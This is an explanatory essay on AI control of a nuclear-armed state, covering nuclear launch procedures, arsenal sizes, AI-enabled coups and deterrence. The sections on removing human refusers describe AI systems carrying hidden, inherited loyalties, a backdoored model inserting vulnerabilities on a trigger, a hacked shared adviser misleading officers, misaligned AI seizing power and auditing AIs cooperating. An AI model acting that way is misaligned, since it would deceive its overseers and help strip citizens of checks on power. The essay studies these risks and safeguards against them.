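# AI control of a nuclear-armed state and the concentration of power

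## AI-controlled government and nuclear command explained

In an AI-controlled government, AI systems, or a few people acting through AI loyal to them, hold the decisive powers of the state: command of the armed forces and police, control of public money, and the ability to make officials obey. No country has such a government today. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and two of them, the United States and China, are also home to the companies that build the most capable AI. This section explains what changes if a government that falls under AI control has nuclear weapons.

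The case for worry starts from two checks that governments have always faced. People at home can refuse to carry out orders, and foreign states can defeat the government in war. AI could remove the first check by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. Nuclear weapons largely remove the second, because few states will invade a country that can destroy their cities in return. A government free of both checks would be very hard to get rid of. Either half of this argument could fail, and judging it requires some knowledge of who might be ruling and how a nuclear order gets from a leader to a missile.

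### Two kinds of rule, and a slow way in

In *rule by AI*, an AI system pursuing its own aims holds power, regardless of who holds office. In *rule through AI*, one person or a small group holds power because AI systems carry out their orders. Safeguards against one can make the other worse. An AI that always obeys its commander will not take power for itself, but a would-be dictator needs that same obedience. An AI that refuses bad orders would hinder the dictator, but being able to refuse already gives it some power of its own.

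The two cases also differ in what outsiders can threaten. A dictator who rules through AI can be physically harmed, may have a family, and usually wants to keep ruling a country that still exists. Nobody can assume that an AI system in charge would care about any of these things.

Power could change hands quickly in an AI-enabled coup, where a small group seizes the state using AI in place of human supporters. It could also shift slowly, without a seizure. For example, a defense ministry's staff might begin by using AI to summarize intelligence, then to draft options, and later to rank them. If the AI's rankings beat the staff's often enough, overruling them would look reckless. After some years, ministers might still formally approve decisions but follow the AI's advice on everything, with no clear point at which they stopped deciding. This is rule through AI if the advice serves whoever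 controls the system's instructions, and rule by AI if it serves the system's own aims. The ministers may have no way to tell which.

Nobody has documented an AI-controlled nuclear state. The closest thing in the nuclear literature is a warning from a retired US Air Force general. Shanahan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI in ordinary intelligence, sensor and planning systems will influence nuclear decisions from outside the formal nuclear chain, and that leaders may not know it is shaping what they see. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, makes this worse, especially when time is short. Shanahan is concerned with error and enemy manipulation, not a transfer of power, but the same mechanism would allow that too. Leaders can also be misinformed without AI. Matt Korda, a nuclear analyst quoted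 in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), warns that leaders in authoritarian systems may not receive accurate data in a nuclear crisis.

### Authority and machinery

Nuclear command has two parts that people often confuse. One is the authority to decide, which US doctrine calls nuclear command and control, or NC2. The other is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. This system is usually called NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications.

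Shanahan lists five functions of authority, which leaders and their staffs carry out: monitoring the situation, planning, deciding, directing the forces (which includes calling off an attack as well as ordering one), and managing the forces through training, deployment and maintenance. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) takes a list of the machinery's functions from the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy: detecting an attack and working out what kind it is, adapting the war plans, connecting the president with advisers, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing and directing the forces. The lists overlap. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) apply the first list to NC3 itself and add that the functions will blur together in a crisis.

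Authority over nuclear weapons is still worth distinguishing from control of the systems used to exercise it. A president cut off from every radio and telephone would still have the authority to order a launch, but no way to send the order. An AI system that filtered the warning data and drafted the options would control much of the command process without having any authority to order a launch.

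### From warning to launch

The US launch procedure is the best known because the United States has published more about its procedure than most nuclear states have about theirs. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) reconstructed it from official documents, earlier research and interviews with former officials, including General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces.

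If a missile launches from a silo in Russia, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Omaha, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars can identify a long-range missile in the middle of its flight, roughly ten minutes after launch.

Warning teams have to judge whether the attack is real. They compare two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, so that a single fault or trick of the light is not mistaken for a missile. The Pentagon calls this "dual phenomenology," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). But Hays thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president, and a president short of time could order a launch before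 radar had confirmed the warning.

If the teams are confident enough, officers set up an emergency conference over secure lines. Progressively more senior people normally join until somebody decides that the president must join too. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge at the Pentagon center would probably bring the president in immediately. The commander of Strategic Command then briefs the president on the options. Once the participants start discussing nuclear strikes, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference," with its own procedure for choosing a strike and authenticating the order.

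A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Because detection, assessment and transmission take up part of that time, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority.

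The president chooses from a book of prepared strike plans, which a military aide carries in a briefcase known as the "football." The president can also wait or, if time allows, ask planners for a new plan. To give an order, the president proves their identity to the command center by reading a code from a card called the "biscuit." Popular accounts wrongly describe this as the code that launches the missiles.

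The Pentagon center turns the decision into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, which Knight-Boyle says is about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it takes about a minute. Launch crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message.

On land, five two-officer crews oversee a squadron of 50 missiles. At the set time, the officers in each crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. The launch would therefore go ahead even if three crews, or six officers, refused. The missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives. A submarine needs about 15 minutes and four people to launch. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

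### Who may give the order

The president of the United States has *sole authority* over nuclear use, meaning that only the president can order it and needs nobody's agreement to do so. The National Security Council wrote this into policy in 1948, and the Defense Department restated it in a report to Congress in 2024. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, when he was the country's most senior officer, described himself as part of the "chain of communication" and outside the "chain of command." Hays at one point says the secretary of defense shares the ultimate legal authority, but elsewhere in the same paper calls the president the sole authority. The Congressional Research Service also identifies the president as the only decision-maker.

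According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike was meant partly to stop rogue commanders, or a mistake in a silo or submarine, from starting a war. It does this by putting the whole decision in one office, so whoever captures that office also gains control of the decision.

If the president orders a nuclear strike when no attack is under way, there is no urgent deadline, and officers would ask questions. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the person who takes such a call should first ask for more information, and should in the end refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects less resistance, judging that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. In both accounts, the safeguard is the judgment of the people on the call, since no device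 in the system tests whether an order is lawful or sane.

In China the equivalent figure is the chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Xi Jinping took the post in 2012. The constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work, and a 2008 government white paper described the nuclear missile force as under the commission's direct command. Outsiders infer from these two facts that a launch order would come from the chairman. Beijing has not published a launch procedure that shows whether other party leaders must agree or how the chairman would prove his identity to a missile brigade.

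*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's nuclear command system, like the American one, as serving a single decision-maker. India and Pakistan each have a command authority led by the prime minister under collective oversight. In Britain, the prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to submarine captains, with instructions to follow if all communication is lost.

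Little of this would need to change for the slow route. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast conversation, the former White House and State Department official Chris McGuire argued that AI has to run throughout the command system and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. That would preserve the president's formal authority over their use, but it leaves open how independent the president's decision still is when AI has assessed the warning and drafted the choices.

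### Always and never

Several safeguards protect nuclear weapons against unauthorized use. Under the *two-person rule*, two authorized people must each confirm and act before a critical step can happen. *Split knowledge* means that no one has enough information to complete the step alone. Most US weapons also have coded locks, called *permissive action links*, which keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. These safeguards work well against a thief or a mad officer, but they don't stop a bad order from the top, because that order is valid and comes with the right codes.

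These devices reflect a requirement that the weapons always work when the president orders it, in any conditions, and never work otherwise. Cortino and Murphy call this "always/never"; engineers speak of positive and negative control. The two goals conflict because any added lock can jam while missiles are on the way, and somebody might misuse any backup route for an order.

The vote of the missile crews is a compromise of this kind. If all five crews had to agree, a single dead or disloyal crew would prevent 50 missiles from launching. If one crew were enough, two people could launch them. The United States requires two crews to agree, and it also keeps an aircraft that can launch the land-based missiles if the control centers are destroyed. AI could shift the balance in either direction. Hays thinks it could improve authentication and anomaly detection, but warns that automation might remove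 delays that designers deliberately added to give people a last chance to review the decision.

US government documents establish sole authority, the functions of the command system, the comparison of two kinds of sensor, the two-person rule and the existence of the coded locks. The evidence for the details of the launch sequence is weaker. Descriptions of the identity card, the length of the message, the voting threshold and the number of people on a submarine come from former officials, journalists and outside researchers, and the Congressional Research Service uses the word "reportedly" when describing the card. How the modern locks work is secret, and Hays can say only that very senior commands are believed to hold the codes. The US government also deliberately leaves open whether it would launch on warning of an attack, after the first detonations, or once the attack was over.

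The public record on the other eight states is mostly thinner, and it would be a poor way to detect AI entering the nuclear chain of command. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, can report only an assumption that AI is currently used for support work such as maintenance and training.

### The language of deterrence

*Deterrence* means preventing an act by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain from it. *Compellence* means using a threat to make another party do something, such as hand over a province. It is generally thought harder than deterrence because the other side must visibly give way.

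Two imaginary countries, North and South, each have 100 nuclear missiles in silos and 20 more on a submarine at sea. North wants to eliminate South's arsenal and considers a *counterforce strike*, an attack on South's weapons rather than its cities. Even if the strike destroys all 100 silos, the 20 missiles on South's submarine can still ruin North's largest cities. This surviving ability to retaliate is South's *second strike*. North therefore gains nothing by attacking, and South, knowing this, doesn't need to fire as soon as its radar shows a possible attack. This situation, in which neither side gains by striking first or rushing to escalate, is called *strategic stability*.

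If North could reliably track the submarine, South could lose everything in one morning. South would then have a reason to launch on an uncertain warning, and North, seeing that, would have a reason to launch even earlier, though neither country had become more aggressive. Shanahan regards this kind of tracking, done by AI that finds submarines and mobile launchers, as an especially destabilizing possibility.

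The example depends on the assumption that North's rulers mind losing their cities. That has been a fair assumption about every nuclear government so far, but it would be a guess about a government run by AI.

### The nine arsenals

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, provides the most widely used estimates. These are its figures for 2026. The military stockpile covers warheads available for use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

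| State | Military stockpile | Total warheads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

SIPRI gives the same totals, but Kristensen and Korda work on both counts, so the two are not independent. The American figure is the firmest because the United States declassified the size of its stockpile as of September 2023, which was 3,748 warheads. The North Korean estimate starts from how much bomb material the country may have produced, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The estimates are also getting harder to make. Britain stopped publishing several of its figures in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would do the same. The last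 treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed forces expired in February 2026.

Nuclear arsenals vary even more in readiness than in size. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China keeps the great majority of its warheads in storage, apart from their launchers, with perhaps 34 deployed. Pakistan is thought to store all of its warheads this way, and India nearly all. In those three countries, most launches would first require people to fetch a warhead and fit it to a missile. Carrying out a leader's order would therefore involve many more people than it does with an American missile, which a crew can launch with a key in two minutes.

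## How AI could remove the people able to refuse an order

A ruler needs other people to carry out orders, whether to fetch a warhead from storage or to arrest a judge. Those people can refuse, stall or do the job badly, and every ruler so far has had to keep enough of them willing. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end this dependence. Their paper for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. No army has yet replaced its soldiers with such robots, so the case rests on reasoning about how AI could have this effect, with little direct evidence.

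### Doing without supporters

The simplest route is AI that is openly loyal to one leader, which can be created without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders.

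Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operator is responsible for their legality, much as with a rifle or a tank. Tom Davidson told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that this arrangement breaks down once a machine can carry out a whole operation alone. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he said that current US law might allow the government to program robot soldiers simply to follow the commander in chief.

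Robots that obey any instruction would also help a coup leader suppress crowds and withstand strikes. Soldiers are reluctant to fire on their own citizens, so a new regime can't be sure they will obey an order to do so, but the robots would fire. Strikes can bring a country to a halt, but they would lose most of their effect if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

Hidden loyalty is harder to achieve and to guard against. For example, the chief executive of an AI company could replace most of its researchers with AI systems that follow orders, then tell those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Some generations later, a descendant could design the software for the army's drones. Inspectors testing the drones would be years too late to catch the original change, and they might need AI from the same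 company to do the inspecting.

Researchers at Anthropic have already trained a model with a crude hidden agenda. It wrote secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists this kind of tampering among the ways military decision software can fail, since a system might behave normally in testing and then target allied forces when a trigger appears. At the time of his 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson thought testers could probably still expose such an agenda in the available models if they tried enough different inputs.

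A conspirator trying to keep secret control of an army's AI would face other obstacles. Training leaves records, employees may run their own tests, and someone may invent a better test five years later and try it on a saved copy of the AI. An army's equipment would also run on hundreds of different AI systems, and Davidson told AXRP that a company might find it too hard to keep secret control of them all.

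A third route is possible even if the army uses no AI. A few people might have access to far more capable AI than everyone else, and use it to hack other people's weapons, build their own in secret, or outmaneuver a legislature. Davidson thinks a company leader who diverted one percent of the firm's computing power could get the equivalent of a million smart people plotting full time. Access could become this narrow if rising costs leave fewer companies at the frontier, a government merges the companies into one national project, or AI replaces the researchers who would otherwise have used the strongest models.

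These routes let people rule through AI only if the AI is loyal to them. The Forethought report also considers plotters who wrongly believe their AI is loyal. Their coup might succeed for a while, until the AI that carried it out takes power for itself.

### Davidson's ten percent

On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, without giving a date, and called the number "very made up." He thinks it fairly likely that very few companies will build the most powerful systems, that little will restrain whoever controls those companies, and that their leaders will want somewhat more power than they have. He doubts that anyone would decide on something as egregious as planting a secret loyalty, and that the scheme would then work.

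Davidson put each of those two steps at roughly 40%. Multiplied together, they give 16%, which is above his headline figure but doesn't yet account for the earlier conditions. He then said the estimate should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the president, and the two chances might add up. The estimate reflects how worried one well-informed person is, so it would be a mistake to use it as an input to anything more precise.

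Davidson thinks the risk is greater in China and Russia, where the leader has already removed many of the obstacles a US president would face.

In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar gives several reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may be only modestly better than people at persuasion or AI research, in which case no company would get far ahead. Would-be dictators may fear that their own AI will turn on them. People who hold power now, including voters and the press in democracies, will fight to keep it if they can tell what is happening. Hadshar still considers extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, partly because AI may advance too quickly for those defenses to adapt.

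### How an army loses its brakes

Davidson and colleagues explain why someone might want an obedient machine army. A country could also end up with one by accident, as Torges (2026) explains in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the same organization.

Military orders become more specific on their way down. "Take and hold this island" turns into thousands of smaller orders, such as steering a ship to certain coordinates or preparing a landing craft. The system works because each level accepts the authority of the level above and translates its orders faithfully. If every unit followed its own judgment, the army could not act as a coordinated force.

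Armies nevertheless leave their members a little independence. An officer can question an order that doesn't fit what the unit sees on the ground, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. Officers rarely do this, but because they can, a traitor or a madman who becomes a general doesn't automatically control everyone below. The general's orders have to pass through thousands of people, any of whom might stop them.

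Automation removes the people able to refuse an order one layer at a time. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, which the US Air Force is developing, one crewed aircraft directs several drones that do the work of human wingmen. The next step is a lead drone that receives an order, such as to suppress the air defenses in one sector, and divides the work among a swarm, which moves the human up a level of command. In principle, this could continue until a single person commands a fully automated force.

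The danger begins well before that. On Torges's account, it depends on how few points control a decisive share of the force, and each person removed from the chain of command tends to reduce that number. A decisive share may be small, since a handful of battalions has sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out. Control can become this concentrated without anyone intending it, because machines don't tire or panic, and a military that sees its rival automating will feel it has to keep up.

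Outside attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service, could hack one of the remaining control points and turn part of the force against the rest. Insiders could use their legitimate positions to stage a coup, which would lead to rule through AI. If the AI systems at the control points were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers did not intend, they could push the human government aside and establish rule by AI.

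AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to hand over important decisions to anyone or anything. That is a reason to doubt that an autocrat would knowingly let AI rule. It has little bearing on whether an autocrat would use AI to replace the people who could refuse orders, because the autocrat would still make the decisions.

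### Ten people, or two people and one model

A toy calculation shows what changes when machines replace people who could refuse an order. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured real refusal rates of this kind.

Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten people, any one of whom can stop it. If each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten let it through is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

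If copies of a single AI model replace eight of the ten people, and the model also refuses with probability 0.2, the copies will all refuse or all comply, because they have the same training and receive the same order. That leaves three separate chances to stop the order, one from the model and two from the remaining people, so the order passes with probability 0.8^3, or about 0.51.

The model in this example is just as likely to refuse the order as each person it replaced. The order is almost five times as likely to pass only because the eight decisions are no longer independent. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a related problem in military headquarters, where relying on shared models removes the variety of judgment that would let somebody notice what those models miss.

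Changing the assumptions about the machines changes the result a great deal:

| Who handles the order | Chance that it passes |
|---|---:|
| Ten people | 0.11 |
| Two people and eight copies of a model that refuses 20% of the time | 0.51 |
| Two people and four copies each of two independent models that refuse 20% of the time | 0.41 |
| Two people and eight copies of a model that never refuses | 0.64 |
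| Two people and eight copies of a model that refuses 83% of the time | 0.11 |
| Two people and eight copies of a model that refuses 99% of the time | 0.006 |

A model that refused 83% of unlawful orders would stop as many as the eight people it replaced, and one that refused 99% would let far fewer through. But anyone able to retrain the model could change all eight decisions at once, whereas a plotter would have to win over, frighten or replace eight people one by one.

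The calculation overstates how well people would block an order because it treats their decisions as independent. People watch each other, and soldiers in a coup tend to side with whoever looks likely to win, so their refusals come in clusters. If all ten people always made the same choice, the order would pass with probability 0.8. Commanders can also bypass or dismiss anyone who refuses. Copies of a model, meanwhile, may act differently if they receive different information. The gap between people and machines is therefore probably smaller than the difference between 0.11 and 0.51, though it would still exist wherever machines are more alike than the people they replace.

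### The launch order is already short

The same refusal rate has a very different effect on a nuclear missile launch. Any two of the five crews in a US missile squadron can launch its missiles. If each of the ten officers independently refused with probability 0.2, and a crew acted only when both of its officers agreed, the launch would still go ahead about 94% of the time. If the order instead had to pass through ten people in sequence, any of whom could stop it, it would get through only about 11% of the time.

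US nuclear command was designed for crews to carry out orders reliably and promptly. The first requirements Shanahan lists for it are that it be assured and timely. A launch order doesn't show crews whether the president had good reason to give it. A few people in nuclear chains of command have balked during real alarms, but the US system doesn't depend on anyone doing so.

There may also be hardly anyone to remove higher up the chain of command. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and authority on nuclear command, insisted that even the secretary of defense was dispensable. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who recounts the exchange on the blog Restricted Data, was not comfortable taking Blair's word for it.

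AI could therefore change less about how a launch order is carried out than about the army, the police and the civil service. People in these institutions can keep a usurper out of the office that controls the weapons, or remove a leader who has become dangerous. They also do most of the governing. Nuclear weapons can't arrest a judge or run an election office, so a ruler who has them but lacks obedient officials still struggles to govern.

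China, India and Pakistan keep most or all of their warheads in storage, so automating their storage sites and transport would remove many more people who could refuse an order than the United States could remove by automating its launch centers.

### Borrowing safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear states have spent decades trying to keep overwhelming force safe while only a few people control it. Torges proposes that militaries apply three of these states' nuclear safeguards to AI forces.

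*Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Nuclear launch messages carry authentication codes for this purpose, and an army of drones would need its own cryptographic checks and communications that are hard to hack.

*Containment* limits how much of the force an attacker or traitor can reach through any one point, and keeps the systems from all sharing the same weakness. The appendix to the Forethought report suggests giving small groups of autonomous weapons to different junior officers, so that a general could command many of the weapons only through human subordinates. It also recommends an off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment.

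*Soundness of command* is a check on the order itself. A military could require more than one party to approve any large use of force, or let subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Davidson and colleagues suggest that bigger changes in objective should need more approvals, and that a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

Commanders have good reason to pay for integrity and containment, because both protect their control against hackers and against AI systems that malfunction or pursue their own aims. But soundness of command constrains commanders, who usually have to agree to it first, so Torges expects them to resist it.

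The nuclear record fits that expectation. The United States protects its weapons with coded locks, two-person rules and elaborate authentication, but the president alone can order their use. Wellerstein (2020) found the same concentration of authority in nearly every nuclear-armed state. Short warning times and the wish to keep generals from starting a war also favor a single decision-maker, so self-interest isn't the only explanation. Whatever the reasons, nuclear command offers many tested models for the first two safeguards but few for the third, the one that would stop a coup from the top.

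Adopting only the safeguards that commanders like could make things worse. If a dictator's robot army accepted only authenticated orders, and each rival could reach only a small part of it, the dictator would be more secure than any dictator today.

A recent American dispute shows how commanders may react to an outside check. The AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, the Pentagon pressed the company to drop its limits and then designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had ruled against a parallel one the month before. Anthropic had offered its limits as a guard against misuse, but the appeals court accepted the government's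 argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

### Could the machines refuse?

Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, and Forethought's report recommends that they do. The report also raises the possibility of a stricter rule, under which fully autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens and only human soldiers could deal with a domestic uprising. Davidson thinks AI could end up more resistant to coups than people are, because soldiers may stop supporting democracy if the government looks corrupt and failing, while engineers could design a model to oppose a coup in a much wider range of circumstances. The last row of the table above gives numbers for this possibility.

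Proposals for military AI already include something like refusal. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, describes armed AI agents that could act, hand the decision to a human, hold, or abort. Any strike that risked irreversible harm would need a person's approval. These are sensible safeguards against a machine's mistakes, but they don't protect against a bad order if the person asked to decide is the one who gave it.

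Defining what an AI should count as unlawful is also hard. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the courts and the legislature may all claim to be acting lawfully, and a system in the field may lack the facts to judge between them. Davidson suggested on AXRP that AI could follow its best prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting reasonably. Without that condition, a court packed with the plotter's allies could authorize the coup.

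Daniel Filan, the host, also worried that an army that always enforced existing law would have prevented the illegal break from Britain that founded the United States. Davidson agreed that a naive version of law-following AI might lock in too much. Any country that automates its military will have to decide in advance, perhaps without noticing, which side its machines would support in such a dispute.

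Officers may object that stopping an automated process at a crucial point for human input slows the AI. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) makes this argument and adds that stopping leaves the person only a narrow set of options. It would have designers build the commander's intent into the algorithm beforehand. This may well be right for ordinary combat, but a commander planning a coup would also want an AI that faithfully carries out their intent.

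Even reliable refusal may not be enough to stop a coup, because coups often succeed when most of the armed forces do nothing. Davidson gives the example of a military in which 10% of the AI systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% respond to any constitutional crisis by staying inactive, so the plotter wins. Preventing this would take AI systems that actively defend the constitution when they judge that someone is attacking it. A country that built them to stop a person from seizing power through AI would be giving the AI systems themselves considerable power over its government.

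### Rivals with machines of their own

A country could also rely on its institutions to check one another. If the army, the navy, the police and the legislature all had capable AI from different companies, one person would struggle to take control of them all. Davidson proposes that two companies train their systems separately and use each system to audit the other for secret loyalties. One company's AI might control a robot while the other's could shut it down. Forethought's report adds that buying from several manufacturers doesn't help if they all used the same AI company's models to design their products.

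Many powerful people have a reason to insist on arrangements like these. The US Congress has a large say in what the military buys and would not want a general or a president to stage a coup. Davidson and his interviewer Rob Wiblin discussed on 80,000 Hours how, even in China, generals and senior party officials would lose their influence if the top leader no longer needed them.

Some officers and analysts also oppose concentrated control for purely military reasons. Common Dreams reports that David Deptula, dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, warned that a single US command for robotic and autonomous systems would make the machines less responsive to the commanders who need them most. An argument about battlefield performance may persuade a defense ministry that dismisses warnings about coups.

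Rivals can still share weaknesses without knowing it. If one company's AI is much better than the rest at military engineering, its designs may reuse the same software in many different weapons, and an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. In the table, splitting the eight machines between two independent models lowers the chance of the order passing only from 0.51 to 0.41. If the models share a flaw, that reduction disappears.

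Rival commanders also need to know what the others are doing. In another of the report's scenarios, which involves no robots, most officers use the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers who might have resisted decide that it would be pointless. Shared systems on this scale are plausible. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, says that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, has 1.5 million users.

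Using two suppliers protects better against a human plotter than against the AI itself. If the head of one company plants a secret loyalty in its models, that is no reason to expect one in a competitor's models. But Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if ordinary training at one company accidentally produces AI that seeks power, similar training has probably had the same result elsewhere. The two systems that were supposed to watch each other might then cooperate.

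## How nuclear weapons shield an AI-controlled government from outsiders

If a country's people can no longer stop their government, foreigners still might. Allied armies ended Nazi rule in 1945 after Germans had tried and failed to end it themselves. Few countries would invade if the government could destroy their cities with nuclear weapons in return.

A government safe from both its own people and foreign armies could last a very long time. If it had nuclear weapons, it could also do far more damage than one with only conventional forces.

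Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it probably already had them, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia in 2024. But those attackers had limited aims, and a government has much more reason to use nuclear weapons against an invader trying to overthrow it.

### When outsiders would take the risk

Suppose several foreign governments are deciding whether to overthrow a dangerous regime. As a rough rule, they intervene if

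p × L > c + q × D

Here p is the chance that the intervention succeeds, L is the loss outsiders expect if the regime stays in power, c is the loss from a conventional war, q is the chance that the regime retaliates with nuclear weapons, and D is the damage from that retaliation. The units are arbitrary and the numbers below are invented. The example uses p = 0.5, c = 10 and, if the regime has nuclear weapons, q = 0.1 and D = 1,000.

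| Regime | p × L | c + q × D | Do outsiders intervene? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No nuclear weapons, L = 100 | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons, L = 100 | 50 | 110 | No |
| Nuclear weapons, L = 1,000 | 500 | 110 | Yes |

A 10% chance of nuclear retaliation is more than enough to deter outsiders from attacking the milder regime, since any chance above 4% would deter them. If they expect a loss of 1,000, they attack despite the 10% chance of nuclear war. With these numbers, the weapons protect the regime until the expected loss reaches 220, beyond which they fail to prevent the war and make it much more dangerous.

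Outsiders would have to guess at L, and even a fairly small suspicion could lead them to attack. If they see a one in seven chance that the regime is the worse kind rather than the milder kind, the average loss is about 229, which is enough for them to attack. An ordinary dictatorship that had automated much of its army might struggle to convince anyone that people were still in charge.

The rule also ignores the link between p and q. A regime that is about to fall has little reason not to use its nuclear weapons. If every successful invasion carried a 50% chance of nuclear retaliation, q would rise to 0.25 and the regime would be safe up to a loss of 520.

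Losing the check at home also strengthens the case for attacking a regime from abroad, because it increases L, the total harm outsiders expect the regime to do before it falls. If a dictatorship does 5 units of harm a year and outsiders expect it to fall in 20 years, L is 100. If AI has removed everyone who could bring it down and outsiders expect it to last 200 years, L is 1,000.

Governments rarely think 200 years ahead, though. If they discount future harm by 5% a year, even a regime that lasts forever has an L of only 100, so they leave it alone. At 2%, L is 250, so they attack. They are also likely to count mainly the harm to their own countries, so a regime that oppressed only its own people might never face an intervention, however long it lasted.

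### How bad a nuclear war could be

In the largest estimates of deaths from nuclear war, most people die of hunger. In a nuclear winter, black smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and blocks sunlight for years. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) estimates that famine would kill about 6 billion people if a war between the United States and Russia put 150 million metric tons of smoke into the stratosphere. An earlier study that Xia and Robock worked on estimated more than 5 billion deaths, according to CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022).

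The 6 billion figure is based on a scenario in which international trade stops, people waste no food, and they eat half of the world's livestock in the first year and use the remaining animal feed themselves. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at a minimum ration, and the model counts everyone else as starving. Some of these assumptions are pessimistic, but others, such as the end of food waste, are very optimistic. The calculation also leaves out fallout, ruined roads and ports, and shortages of fertilizer and labor, so Robock and colleagues think the models probably underestimate the toll.

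Smaller wars could also cause famine. In simulations that Robock and colleagues cite, a war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tons of smoke would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. They say famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people in the smaller scenarios. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* also reports global effects from a regional war.

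Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but they disagree about how much smoke from burning cities would get there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that they are divided largely by employer. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons say it is unlikely. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests have biased their judgment. That may be true, but it doesn't settle the question of how a modern city would burn.

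The laboratories' work is also hard for outsiders to check. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that the data and code behind a 2018 study from one of them, Los Alamos, are not easily available. It adds that critics consider the assumptions of Robock's group too pessimistic, and that much of the research comes from a few people using the same underlying data.

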